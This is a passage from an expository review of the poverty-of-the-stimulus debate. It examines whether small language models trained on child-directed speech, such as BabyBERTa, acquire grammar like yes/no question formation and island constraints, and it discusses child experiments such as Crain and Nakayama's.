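# Small child-directed training corpora, grammatical competence in language models, and innate language-learning biases

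## The learning problem and how language models are used to test it

Children learn most of the grammar of their first language by about the age of five, from the speech around them and with little explicit correction. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that this speech does not determine the grammar children learn, so they must have innate biases that help them learn it. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have disputed this poverty-of-the-stimulus argument ever since. One way to test it is to give a learner without those biases the language a child hears and see what grammar it learns. For most of that time nobody could do this, but language models, programs that learn to predict words from text, now allow something close to it. Researchers train small models on a few million words of speech addressed to children, or on a mixture of speech and simple text about the size of a child's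 language input, and then test their grammar.

### Two rules that fit the same questions

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a verb such as *is*, *can* or *has*, to the front. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) introduces two possible rules for this with the example "Those are your checkers", which becomes "Are those your checkers?" The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the same question here because the statement has only one auxiliary, as is the case for nearly all the yes/no questions people use.

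The two rules produce different questions from "The boy who has talked can read". The first auxiliary is *has*, but it sits inside "who has talked", a clause that describes the boy. The auxiliary of the main clause, "the boy … can read", is *can*. The hierarchical rule therefore produces "Can the boy who has talked read?", which is grammatical, while the linear rule produces "Has the boy who talked can read?", which is not. To use the hierarchical rule, a learner has to group words into phrases nested inside other phrases, which linguists call phrase structure. The linear rule needs only the order of the words. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) point out in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* that a learner who knew nothing about human languages might therefore take the linear rule to be the simpler guess.

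Simple questions are consistent with other rules too. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list several, including fronting the last auxiliary and fronting the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A learner who relies on data alone has to eliminate even the prime-number rule, which fits "Those are your checkers" because *are* is the second word. One well-chosen sentence is not enough to eliminate every wrong rule. In "The boy who has talked can read", the main auxiliary is also the last one, so eliminating the last-auxiliary rule takes a sentence like "The boy can see the dog that is barking".

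Defenders of the argument say that speakers know more than which strings of words are grammatical. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, 2011) discusses the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" Speakers understand it as asking whether eagles that fly are able to eat. They cannot use it to ask whether eagles that are able to fly do eat, although that is a coherent question. On this view, a child learns which meanings a sentence cannot have, so a learner that only sorted grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones would have learned only part of what the child learns.

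### The argument in steps

The steps below apply the outline in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) to yes/no questions.

1. A learner has to acquire some target knowledge, in this case how English forms yes/no questions.
2. The learner chooses from a set of possible hypotheses, H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}. The hierarchical rule is h₀, the correct one, and the linear rule is one of its rivals.
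3. The input is limited. It is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it does not eliminate most of the rivals.
4. Learners reliably arrive at h₀ all the same.
5. Learners must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to h₀.

Before drawing the conclusion, Yang and colleagues add that it is "not obvious" how a purely general learning procedure could tell h₀ from its rivals. This is a weaker claim than saying that it is impossible, and much of the later dispute is about the difference between the two claims.

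Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complained that writers kept invoking the argument without stating it, and offered a deductive version. Its first premise is that children learn language either from data alone, by the methods they use to learn anything else, or with the help of inborn linguistic information. The second is that someone who learns from data alone can never learn a fact without the crucial evidence for it. The third is that children do learn such facts, and it follows that they have inborn linguistic information. The argument is valid, so its success depends on whether children really do learn things for which they lack the crucial evidence. To show this for a particular fact, a defender has to describe what children come to know, identify the sentences that would teach it, and give reason to think it could not be learned from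 data alone without those sentences. The defender then has to show that children do not hear those sentences but acquire the knowledge anyway. Pullum and Scholz give the deliberately silly example of someone who had never met the phrase "by and large", yet judged it grammatical and rejected "by and small", which would satisfy every requirement.

Even a successful case may not fully establish step 5. Perfors and colleagues distinguish the specific rule for forming questions from the more abstract knowledge that leads a child to it, namely that grammatical rules apply to phrase structure. The argument shows that the child needs the abstract knowledge, but to conclude that this knowledge is innate, one must also show that the child could not have learned it, or at least not before the specific rule. Step 4 also has critics. Perfors and colleagues cite experiments in which children aged three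 to five formed complex questions without the linear error, and later work in which six- and seven-year-olds occasionally produced questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?"

### What counts as evidence

Step 3 depends on what a child can learn from. Direct evidence consists of input sentences that themselves rule out the wrong rule, while indirect evidence comes from related structures, and the learner has to work out its bearing on the rule. Positive evidence concerns what is grammatical and negative evidence what is not. The two distinctions cross:

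| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The child hears "Can the boy who has talked read?" | A parent tells the child that "Has the boy who talked can read?" is wrong |
| Indirect | The child hears "What can the boy read?", where the auxiliary also comes before the subject | The child makes the mistake and the parent repeats the question in its correct form |

Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, writes that parents seldom correct grammar outright and that children seem to ignore them when they do. Pullum and Scholz treat this shortage of negative evidence as a separate problem, which they call stimulus absence, about how learners ever conclude that anything is ungrammatical. The argument over yes/no questions is mostly about positive evidence. Legate and Yang, in a count that Perfors and colleagues report, found that questions of the decisive kind made up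 between 0.045% and 0.068% of sentences in transcripts of speech to two children. There is no agreed standard for how many would be enough. Perfors and colleagues think the count misses the main point, because a child learns a whole grammar at once and may find support for phrase structure in sentences of all kinds, not just questions.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one, because a sentence like "Are those your checkers?" fits the hierarchical rule, the linear rule and the prime-number rule equally well. A bias may be specific to language and help with no other kind of learning, or it may be general, like a preference for simpler explanations or a limited memory that gives more weight to nearby words.

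A hierarchical bias is an inductive bias for rules stated over phrase structure, and it could in principle be either specific to language or more general. As Perfors and colleagues observe, people also use nested structures to represent family trees, organisations and plans, so a readiness to look for them need not be specific to language. Chomsky's 1980 formulation is much stronger. In it, the mind's notation for grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost", so the learner never considers the linear rule. This is an innate hierarchical constraint, whereas a preference would leave the linear rule available, and enough evidence could overturn it.

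A bias need not be innate, either. Pearl points out that a child may bring to one problem something learned earlier from other data. That earlier learning must be explained too, however, and the chain of explanations ends in something the child was born with, because kittens that hear the same speech do not learn language. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether any of the innate part is specific to language. Those who think so need only one indispensable piece of innate linguistic knowledge to be right, while their opponents have to explain every case without any.

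Researchers can observe a learner's inductive bias by training it on data that fit two rules and then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. For yes/no questions, they can train the learner to turn statements into questions using only sentences with one auxiliary, then have it convert "The boy who has talked can read". The auxiliary it puts first shows which rule it inferred.

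### Why researchers train small models

Searching transcripts for decisive sentences cannot settle whether a child's input is sufficient. If the search finds none, a capable learner might still have used other clues, and if it finds a few, the learner might have treated them as noise. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) concludes that an actual learner is needed. Ideally, this learner could represent the grammar without favouring it in advance, it would learn from a corpus like a child's input, and researchers could check what it had acquired. No current system meets all these conditions, and Lan and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for a better learner that may come later.

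The best-known language models don't meet the second requirement, so their grammatical ability cannot answer the question. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words, or some 20,000 years of human exposure. Current models are trained on trillions. The kind of text also differs. Yedetore and colleagues note that sentences average 25 words in Wikipedia and 5 in transcripts of speech to children. A large model's training text may contain many thousands of sentences like "Can the boy who has talked read?", so its success does not show that a child's few examples, or none, would have been enough. Warstadt and Bowman had already made this point about their own experiments in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*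 (2020), and called for repeating them with less text, closer to what children hear. Small corpora remove the advantage of scale, and since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for researchers, has set limits of 10 million and 100 million words on training text.

Much of the text comes from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations between children and the adults around them. Researchers usually study child-directed speech, meaning speech addressed to children, through CHILDES, but Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) warn in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that a significant share of the database is the children's own talk. Warstadt and Bowman put all its American and British English at about 20 million words, including children's utterances, while Yedetore and colleagues used only the North American part without those utterances, which left 9.6 million. Most studies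 take child-sized input to be roughly 10 to 50 million words, the range for what a child hears by about age five, so many add film subtitles, stories or simple encyclopaedia articles. Transcripts leave out intonation and the scene in front of the child, but they include punctuation and spaces between words, which speech lacks. Models usually train on the corpus for several full passes, called epochs.

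### The models

A next-word model predicts each word from the words before it. The GPT models work this way, and they can generate sentences as well as score them.

A masked model learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides of the gap. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Bazin and colleagues think next-word models are better suited to studying children, for two reasons. Children learn to produce sentences, which masked models do not do in the ordinary way, and the probabilities from next-word models help predict how long people take to read each word.

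Researchers build either type on one of several architectures. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. That list has to retain any information about an early word that matters later.

A transformer keeps a separate representation of each word in its context and, for every prediction, computes how much weight to give each one, an operation called attention. A word at the start of a long sentence can therefore influence a prediction as directly as a neighbouring word.

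Neither design has phrase structure built in, so Yedetore and colleagues describe both as lacking a hierarchical bias. Lan and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that nobody understands these networks well enough to be certain they are neutral. For comparison, many studies add an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences and cannot use earlier context.

### Scoring a minimal pair

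A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and one not. The usual test compares the probabilities that a model gives them. A next-word model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that is certain has none. Adding up the surprisals of all the words gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. Perplexity turns the average back into a plain number:

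perplexity = 2^(total surprisal ÷ number of words)

A perplexity of 24 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers also compute perplexity on text held back from training to see how well a model has learned the kind of language it was trained on.

With invented numbers, the two questions about the boy might come out like this:

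| Sentence | Surprisal of each word, in bits | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the boy who has talked read? | 4, 2, 5, 5, 3, 6, 7 | 32 | 23.8 |
| Has the boy who talked can read? | 5, 2, 5, 6, 6, 9, 6 | 39 | 47.6 |

The grammatical question has the lower total and the lower perplexity, so the model passes. The difference of 7 bits makes that question 2⁷, or 128, times as probable as the other. Most of the difference comes from *can* in the second sentence, which the model gives a probability of only 1 in 512 after "Has the boy who talked". The two questions contain the same seven words in a different order, so neither length nor word frequency can explain the result. Test designers try to match their pairs in this way because longer sentences and sentences with rarer words tend to get lower probabilities whether or not they are grammatical. When lengths differ, the total and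 the perplexity can disagree because only perplexity divides by the number of words.

A masked model does not predict words from left to right, so researchers score sentences differently. They hide the words one at a time, record the probability the model gives each hidden word based on all the others, and multiply the results. Warstadt and Bowman call the product a pseudo-likelihood. Researchers compare it within a pair in the same way, although it is not the probability of the sentence, because its factors also depend on later words.

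A grammar test score is the share of minimal pairs a model gets right. A model that passes 400 of 500 pairs scores 80%, while guessing would give about 50%. A pair counts as one pass whether the model favors the grammatical sentence by seven bits or a hundredth of a bit. Some linguists doubt that such passes show grammatical competence, since people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another.

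## The view that child-sized input is enough for a general learner

Some researchers think that children need no innate bias specific to language, because a general-purpose learner could work out the grammar from what children hear. They accept that such a learner would need some inductive biases, but think general ones are enough. They try to show this by building learners without language-specific biases and testing what they acquire.

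### What a successful learner would prove

Warstadt and Bowman treat language learning as a combination of a learner, with whatever biases it starts with, and an environment, which includes the amount and kind of language, the accompanying sights and sounds, and the chance to talk to others. An advantage is anything in the learner or the environment that makes the learner more likely to acquire some target knowledge. Researchers can test whether an advantage is necessary by removing it and checking whether the learner still acquires the target. A single success proves that the target is learnable without it. In the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the advantage is an innate bias and the target is knowledge such as how to form yes/no questions.

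The proof applies to children only if the learner has no other advantage that children lack, which rules out models trained on trillions of words. The learner can be worse off than a child. Warstadt and Bowman give the example of "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", in which the last verb is embedded three clauses deep. To test whether children must hear such sentences to notice that *live* would be wrong there, researchers could delete every sentence of this type from a corpus and train a model on the rest. If the model still prefers *lives*, the result probably holds for children too, even though the model has no experience of the world, because such experience should only make learning easier. If the model fails, the cause may be either the missing sentences or the lack of experience.

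A model's success on child-sized input is more informative than its failure, because researchers can easily limit a model's text but can't give it everything else a child has. Failure could be more informative if the model had every advantage a child has, since it would then be strong evidence that the input is insufficient. Warstadt and Bowman conclude that the method is better suited to refuting claims of innateness than to supporting them.

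They also define innate advantage formally, as the probability that a learner reaches an acceptable grammar across the environments it might meet:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e in which L(e) ∈ H\*

A learner L's innate advantage is the probability that L(e), the grammar it arrives at in environment e, belongs to H\*, the set of grammars that would pass for a native speaker's. A learner that succeeded in three out of four equally likely environments would have an innate advantage of 0.75. For the existence proof to work, the model's innate advantage should be no higher than a child's. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that nobody can calculate this for a child, so they rely on informal evidence. Untrained LSTMs and transformers do not favour hierarchical rules in experiments, and the same designs work well in many fields besides language. Warstadt and Bowman therefore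 expect a newborn to lean more strongly towards human-like grammars than an untrained network does.

Even if a general learner acquired grammatical knowledge from child-sized input, that knowledge could still be innate in children, because a child born with it has a head start. This result would remove the argument that the knowledge must be innate because it can't be learned, but there could be other reasons to think it is innate.

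### A learner that compares whole grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier offered an early proof of this kind in 2011. Their learner compares candidate grammars and chooses the one that best explains a sample of child-directed speech, rather than predicting words. They took CHILDES transcripts of speech to one child and replaced the words with their parts of speech, which left about 2,300 distinct sentence patterns. The candidates included a plain list of the patterns, finite-state grammars (which build a sentence from left to right) and context-free grammars (which build phrases inside other phrases).

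The comparison uses Bayes' rule, in which G is a grammar and D the data:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

P(G), the prior, is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules. P(D | G) is higher for grammars that allow the observed sentences without allowing many others. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the best grammar is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits to write down the grammar and the bits to pick out the observed sentences using it. These invented numbers show how the winner can change as the data grow:

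| | Grammar | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patterns, list | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 10 patterns, context-free grammar | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 2,000 patterns, list | 20,000 | 22,000 | 42,000 |
| 2,000 patterns, context-free grammar | 2,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |

The list always fits the data most closely, but it needs a new entry for every pattern. The context-free grammar needs only one rule for phrases like "the boy", which it can use wherever they appear. Likewise, in the real comparison, grammars without phrase structure did best on small sets of very frequent patterns, and a context-free grammar did best once the sample was larger. That grammar could also produce questions like "Can the boy who has talked read?", although the sample contained none. The evidence for the grammar was indirect and spread across sentences of all kinds.

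Warstadt and Bowman point out that Perfors and colleagues' learner considered only a few types of formal grammar, so it started with far more weight on English-like grammars than an LSTM or a transformer does. Berwick and colleagues replied that Perfors and colleagues had changed the question, because Chomsky's argument concerned why the rule for forming questions depends on phrase structure. A child could know that "the boy who has talked" is a phrase and still move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. A grammar that only generates strings also doesn't explain why "Can eagles that fly eat?" can't mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?"

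The reply counts against any claim to have solved the whole problem, but Perfors and colleagues aimed only to show that a learner able to represent phrase structure could infer from child-directed speech that English has it. Their result supports that. It does not show how a child gets from phrase structure to the rule for forming questions, or whether a learner with a much wider range of hypotheses would reach the same conclusion.

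### BabyBERTa

Neural networks have that wider range, but early results with limited text were discouraging. The standard test was BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 types of English minimal pair in 12 categories. Warstadt and Bowman report scores that Zhang and colleagues measured for RoBERTa, a masked language model based on BERT. When trained on about 30 billion words, the model came within two percentage points of human accuracy in six categories. It did so in at most two categories when trained on 100 million words, and in one when trained on 10 million.

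Pannitto and Herbelot used an LSTM in *Recurrent babbling* (2020) to test how much grammar a general learner could find in limited input. They described the LSTM as a general mechanism for attention and memory with no grammatical knowledge built in. *BabyBERTa*, by Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), started the current line of work with transformers. They trained a small masked model on about 5 million words of American speech addressed to children between one and six, taken from CHILDES. Most of it was casual talk at home. Sentences averaged 6.4 words, and 42% were questions.

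RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, did badly on this corpus. Huebner and colleagues suspected that designs meant for billions of words would not suit a few million, so they tried smaller networks and different training settings. Their model, BabyBERTa, has 8 layers instead of 12 and a vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces instead of 50,000. They give its size as 5 million parameters in one place and 8 million in another, and the larger figure fits their statement that it has about 15 times fewer parameters than RoBERTa-base. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with a day on 1,024 for RoBERTa-base.

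The most important change Huebner and colleagues made was to stop asking the model to predict words it could already see. In ordinary masked training, a program picks 15% of the words for the model to predict and hides most of them, but leaves one in ten of those it picked visible. BERT's developers did this to get the model used to text without gaps, which it would meet in later applications. But the model only has to copy a visible word to predict it, and it learns nothing from copying about how words depend on each other. Without these predictions, the model's average grammar test score rose from 56.4% to 80.5%.

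Huebner and colleagues wrote a new grammar test, Zorro, because BLiMP contains many words that rarely or never occur in speech to children. Zorro covers 13 grammatical phenomena with 23 types of sentence pair and 2,000 pairs of each type. Its content words are about equally frequent in the child-directed speech, simplified news and Wikipedia text that the team used for training. The sentences deliberately make little sense, so that a model cannot pass by knowing which words tend to occur together.

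| Phenomenon | Pair types | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 2 | This color must be commercial | "this colors" |
| Subject–verb agreement | 4 | Where does the bird go? | "the birds" |
| Gender agreement | 1 | She will give herself the wire | "himself" |
| Argument structure | 3 | Will Robert eat? | "force" for "eat" |
| Binding | 1 | Sarah thinks about herself making a tree | "makes" |
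| Case | 1 | They gave the person the tour | "The person gave they" |
| Ellipsis | 1 | Allen got one Roman brain and Chris got two | "one brain" and "two Roman" |
| Filler-gap | 2 | Laura got the suit that the bird cut | "got what the suit cut" |
| Irregular verbs | 1 | Sarah spoke without thinking last night | "spoken" |
| Islands | 2 | What did Robert eat while facing the kiss? | "eat the kiss while facing" |
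| Local attractor | 1 | Can the husband change? | "changes" |
| Words like *ever* | 2 | Would William ever keep the movie? | "William would ever" |
| Quantifiers | 2 | There was a leg that Anne made | "most leg" |

On this test, RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words of web text, scored 81.0%. BabyBERTa came within half a point of that after training on about one six-thousandth as many words, fewer than a child is likely to hear by age six. Its design includes nothing specific to nouns, phrases or questions. Huebner and colleagues concluded that masked training can yield strong grammatical knowledge from a small corpus of child-directed speech, although the same model did slightly better when trained on simplified news articles. BabyBERTa's score is close to what the existence proof requires.

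### How far the BabyBERTa result goes

The 80.5% score came from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random starting values. The average across ten runs was about 78%.

A larger problem is the way Huebner and colleagues scored the sentences. They gave the model the whole sentence with nothing hidden and added up its prediction errors at every position. They also tried the usual pseudo-likelihood method, which hides one word at a time, and compared the two on the same test:

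| Model and training text | Whole sentence visible | One word hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, 5 million words of speech to children | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| BabyBERTa with ordinary masked training, same text | 60.5% | 77.6% |
| RoBERTa-base, same text | 59.9% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa-base, 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | 64.4% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, 30 billion words of web text | 82.5% | 90.2% |

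A model that has learned to copy visible words does poorly when the whole sentence is visible, because it can predict every word, grammatical or not, by copying it. Hiding the words removes this handicap. RoBERTa-base then reaches 90.2%, and BabyBERTa gets more than twice as many pairs wrong. The gain from changing the masked training also shrinks to less than half a point, which suggests that the change mostly helped the scoring detect the model's knowledge and added little to that knowledge. BabyBERTa's other adjustments did help, since even with ordinary masked training it beat RoBERTa-base by about five points when both were trained on the same speech. Huebner and colleagues defend the whole-sentence method as closer to how a person judges a sentence. That may be so, but the method understates what the larger model knows, so it cannot show that the two models know equally much.

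BabyBERTa's average also hides chance-level performance on gender agreement, ellipsis, words like *ever*, quantifiers such as "at least" and "more than", and one of the two types of island. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "What did Robert eat the kiss while facing?" is ungrammatical because *what* belongs after *facing*, inside the *while* clause, which is called an adjunct island. Island constraints are among the principles that linguists in Chomsky's tradition have most often taken to be innate, so failure here matters more to the argument than success with "this color".

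The test was also easier because Huebner and colleagues left out sentence types on which earlier models had scored poorly. On BLiMP itself, BabyBERTa scored 61.6%, compared with 85.4% for RoBERTa-base trained on 30 billion words and 62.1% for RoBERTa-base trained on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. The researchers argue that BLiMP underestimates their model because it uses words that were not in its training data, and a larger vocabulary did raise the score slightly, to 63.2%. The model's grammatical knowledge probably lies somewhere between the two test results.

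Huebner and colleagues called for tests of more phenomena, and of languages other than English, before anyone drew strong conclusions about what is learnable. BabyBERTa supports the existence proof for some parts of grammar but not for the constraints it failed to learn. Child-sized models have since improved, but Bazin and colleagues reviewed the main studies up to 2026 and found that these models generally still fall short of people on grammar tests.

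### Questions with *what* and *who*

Islands are part of a wider dispute about questions that start with a word like *what* or *who*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall a 2015 review in which Everaert, Chomsky and colleagues argued that statistical learners could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built the right structures into them.

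Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) tested this kind of claim in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*. In "I know what the mechanic fixed yesterday", *what* is a filler, and the place after *fixed* where the object would normally go is a gap. "I know what the mechanic fixed the car yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a filler without a gap, and "I know that the mechanic fixed yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a gap without a filler. Wilcox and colleagues compared a next-word model's surprisal in all four combinations of filler and gap, present or absent. A model that has learned the dependency should assign lower surprisal to a gap, and higher surprisal to an object, when the sentence contains *what*.

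They then placed the gap inside an island, where English does not allow it. A model that has learned the constraint should no longer predict a gap for *what* there, so the filler should have less effect. The neural networks learned the basic dependency, maintained it over long distances, and predicted gaps much less strongly inside most islands. Because nobody had built the constraints into the networks, Wilcox and colleagues took these results as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for these structures.

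The test is better designed than a single minimal pair because it separates the effect of the filler from how likely the gap is anyway. The models ranged from an LSTM trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia to GPT-3. The LSTM's 90 million words are within the range that Warstadt and Bowman estimate for a child up to puberty, but the training text is the weak point, because encyclopaedia articles are very different from what children hear. Lan and colleagues have since replied that the models fail on rarer questions with two gaps.

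### Piantadosi's case from large models

Piantadosi (2024) states the view most forcefully, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which first circulated in 2023. Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, starts by observing that large language models write complex grammatical text although their developers built in none of the principles that Chomsky's tradition considered necessary. The models' architecture could also represent linear rules, so on this account they must learn hierarchical ones from the data. Early in 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the second *is* to the front.

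Piantadosi also doubts that learners face a problem about which auxiliary to move. This problem arises only if we assume that speakers make questions out of statements. A next-word model is trained on questions and statements as separate sentences and learns to predict both, so it never has to select which *is* to move to the front.

Chomsky once remarked that a child could not learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. Piantadosi replies that the parameters are not independent. Training adjusts them all together in the direction that reduces the error, so one sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of them. Many different settings also produce the same behaviour, so the learner does not need to find one exact answer. Chomsky's objection would apply equally to the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, far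 more than 3 billion letters of DNA could specify one by one.

Piantadosi also disputes the belief that learning without innate constraints is provably impossible. Linguists often cite a 1967 result by Gold as showing that no learner can identify a grammar from positive evidence alone unless something restricts the possible grammars in advance. Piantadosi points to later work by Chater and Vitányi, who proved that a learner can find the right grammar among all possible computations using only positive evidence. Their idealised learner has unlimited computing power, so the proof is about the information in the sentences and leaves open whether a child could extract it.

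None of this shows that a child's input is enough, and Piantadosi concedes that the training sets are thousands of times too large. The reply is that most of the extra text teaches something other than grammar. Piantadosi cites the same work by Zhang and colleagues that Warstadt and Bowman use. He stresses its finding that models learn most features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words, and after that mainly acquire knowledge of the world and other skills. Warstadt and Bowman stress that models trained on that much text still fall short of people on BLiMP. The two readings are compatible, since a model can represent most of English syntax and still misjudge many sentences. Which matters more depends on whether the rules models still get wrong are the ones linguists claim are innate.

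Piantadosi predicted that learning from child-sized input would be possible "with small architectural tweaks". BabyBERTa's results fit this prediction for some phenomena. Piantadosi's paper has also found some sympathy among linguists in Chomsky's tradition. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and says the evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument partly supports it.

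### Futrell and Mahowald's more measured version

Futrell and Mahowald reject both the idea that language models make linguistic theory unnecessary and the idea that linguists can ignore the models. They accept that learning requires an inductive bias, and they consider it meaningless to ask what a learner could learn from data alone. They disagree with Chomsky's tradition about what form the bias has to take.

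As a model becomes more flexible, its errors on new data fall at first and then rise as it starts to fit accidents in the training data. Machine-learning researchers found in the late 2010s that the errors often fall again if the model is made more flexible still, past the point where it could memorise all its training data. They call this double descent. Earlier statistical theory described only the first fall and the rise, which seemed to support the traditional argument for innate restrictions on learning. According to that argument, a learner able to represent too many hypotheses would memorise its data instead of finding the pattern behind them, so something had to restrict its choices. Linguists found an innate grammar attractive as that restriction because it could also explain why human languages resemble each other.

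Futrell and Mahowald explain this by a soft bias. Very flexible networks can represent bad hypotheses, but training tends to steer them towards simple ones. For yes/no questions, training would favour the hierarchical rule without ruling out the linear one. On this view, learners could have innate restrictions but would not need them to generalise well. People may still have innate biases specific to language, and these could also be soft.

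They support this with an experiment that removes direct evidence, as recommended in the existence proof. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. It could contain "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The text therefore fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. On test sentences like the second, where the rules require different verb forms, the models preferred *is*, which agrees with the subject. This is good evidence that a network without built-in grammar can prefer a hierarchical generalisation even when it has seen no direct evidence for it, although the training text was artificial and not speech to children.

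Futrell and Mahowald concede more than Piantadosi about the amount of text. They accept that a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument survives, because networks do not acquire their grammar from the same amount and kind of data as children, but they deny that this is evidence for innate grammar. Researchers have built phrase structure into networks many times, and these networks learn somewhat more from the same text but remain far behind children. Something else might close the gap, such as better general learning algorithms or information from sight and sound. Futrell and Mahowald therefore think the burden of proof now falls on those who believe innate grammatical structure makes the difference, because formal linguistics has not produced a model that learns language as well as neural networks do.

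## The view that children need an innate preference for hierarchical rules

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition think children's behaviour already supports their view, so they do not accept that the burden of proof falls on them. They argue that a child learning from data alone should first try the linear rule, because it looks simpler, and drop it later. Children instead seem to use the hierarchical rule from their first complex questions. Legate and Yang take this as evidence of innate knowledge, and in 2002 they wrote that learning with its help was still "the only game in town".

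### Chomsky's claim

Chomsky first used the fronting of auxiliaries to show that grammatical rules depend on phrase structure in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Pullum and Scholz trace the example through eight or nine of his writings and find the link to innateness worked out more fully in 1971. That year he described the dependence on structure as an "innate schematism" that the mind applies to experience. Crain and Nakayama set out to test this claim in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987). By 1975 Chomsky was stating this innate hierarchical constraint as an instruction in the child's mind: "Construct a structure-dependent rule, ignoring all structure-independent rules."

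Chomsky meant the principle to cover every rule in every language, not just English questions. Pullum and Scholz object that a child learning English does not need to know what is true of all languages. They argue that anyone who counts the general principle among the things children come to know is assuming innate knowledge from the start.

In a debate published in 1980, Chomsky added that someone could live a whole life without hearing a sentence that separates the two rules, and would still choose the right rule the first time it mattered. He also said that people rarely produce such sentences themselves. Pullum and Scholz point out that this second remark weakens the first, because some speakers may have learned the linear rule without anyone noticing. To find out which rule children have, researchers had to get them to ask such questions.

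Crain and Nakayama had a further argument for expecting no linear errors. If a child started with the linear rule and asked "Is the man who tall is in the other room?", correction from adults would be unlikely to help, since children who make errors like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" do so from about age three until at least seven. Hearing the correct question, "Is the man who is tall in the other room?", might not help either, because the child could learn a rule that produces it and still keep the old one. This problem does not arise if children never consider linear rules.

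Crain and Nakayama discuss a gap in the argument. A child might assume that a language has only one way of forming each type of sentence unless the input shows two, so learning the right rule would replace the wrong one. They reply, crediting Steven Pinker, that it is unclear how to apply such a principle to rules of syntax. A probabilistic learner needs no special principle, though. A grammar that allows both forms has to spread its probability over more sentences, so it becomes less likely relative to the correct grammar each time the child hears only the correct form. The learner that Perfors and colleagues built works this way, and next-word models also learn to assign low probability to word sequences that never appear. The unlearning problem is therefore serious for a child who collects rules one at a time, but much less so for one who keeps track of which forms are missing.

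### Crain and Nakayama's experiment with children

Crain and Nakayama tested thirty children aged three years two months to five years eleven months. One experimenter operated a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character, and the other told the child what to ask it about a set of pictures, for instance "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The doll answered yes or no, and when the answer was appropriate, the child pretended to feed the doll.

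After practicing with three simple questions, each child had six complex ones to ask. All six had a clause describing the subject, with one auxiliary inside the clause and another after it. A child using the linear rule would have asked "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The children produced 168 questions, and none contained this error.

The children did make other mistakes. In 39 questions, or 23%, they put an auxiliary at the front without removing one from its original place, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In other cases they restarted the question partway through, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" The questions with an extra auxiliary left some doubt about which rule the children were using, because the auxiliaries in the original places were both *is*, and the one at the front could have been a copy of either.

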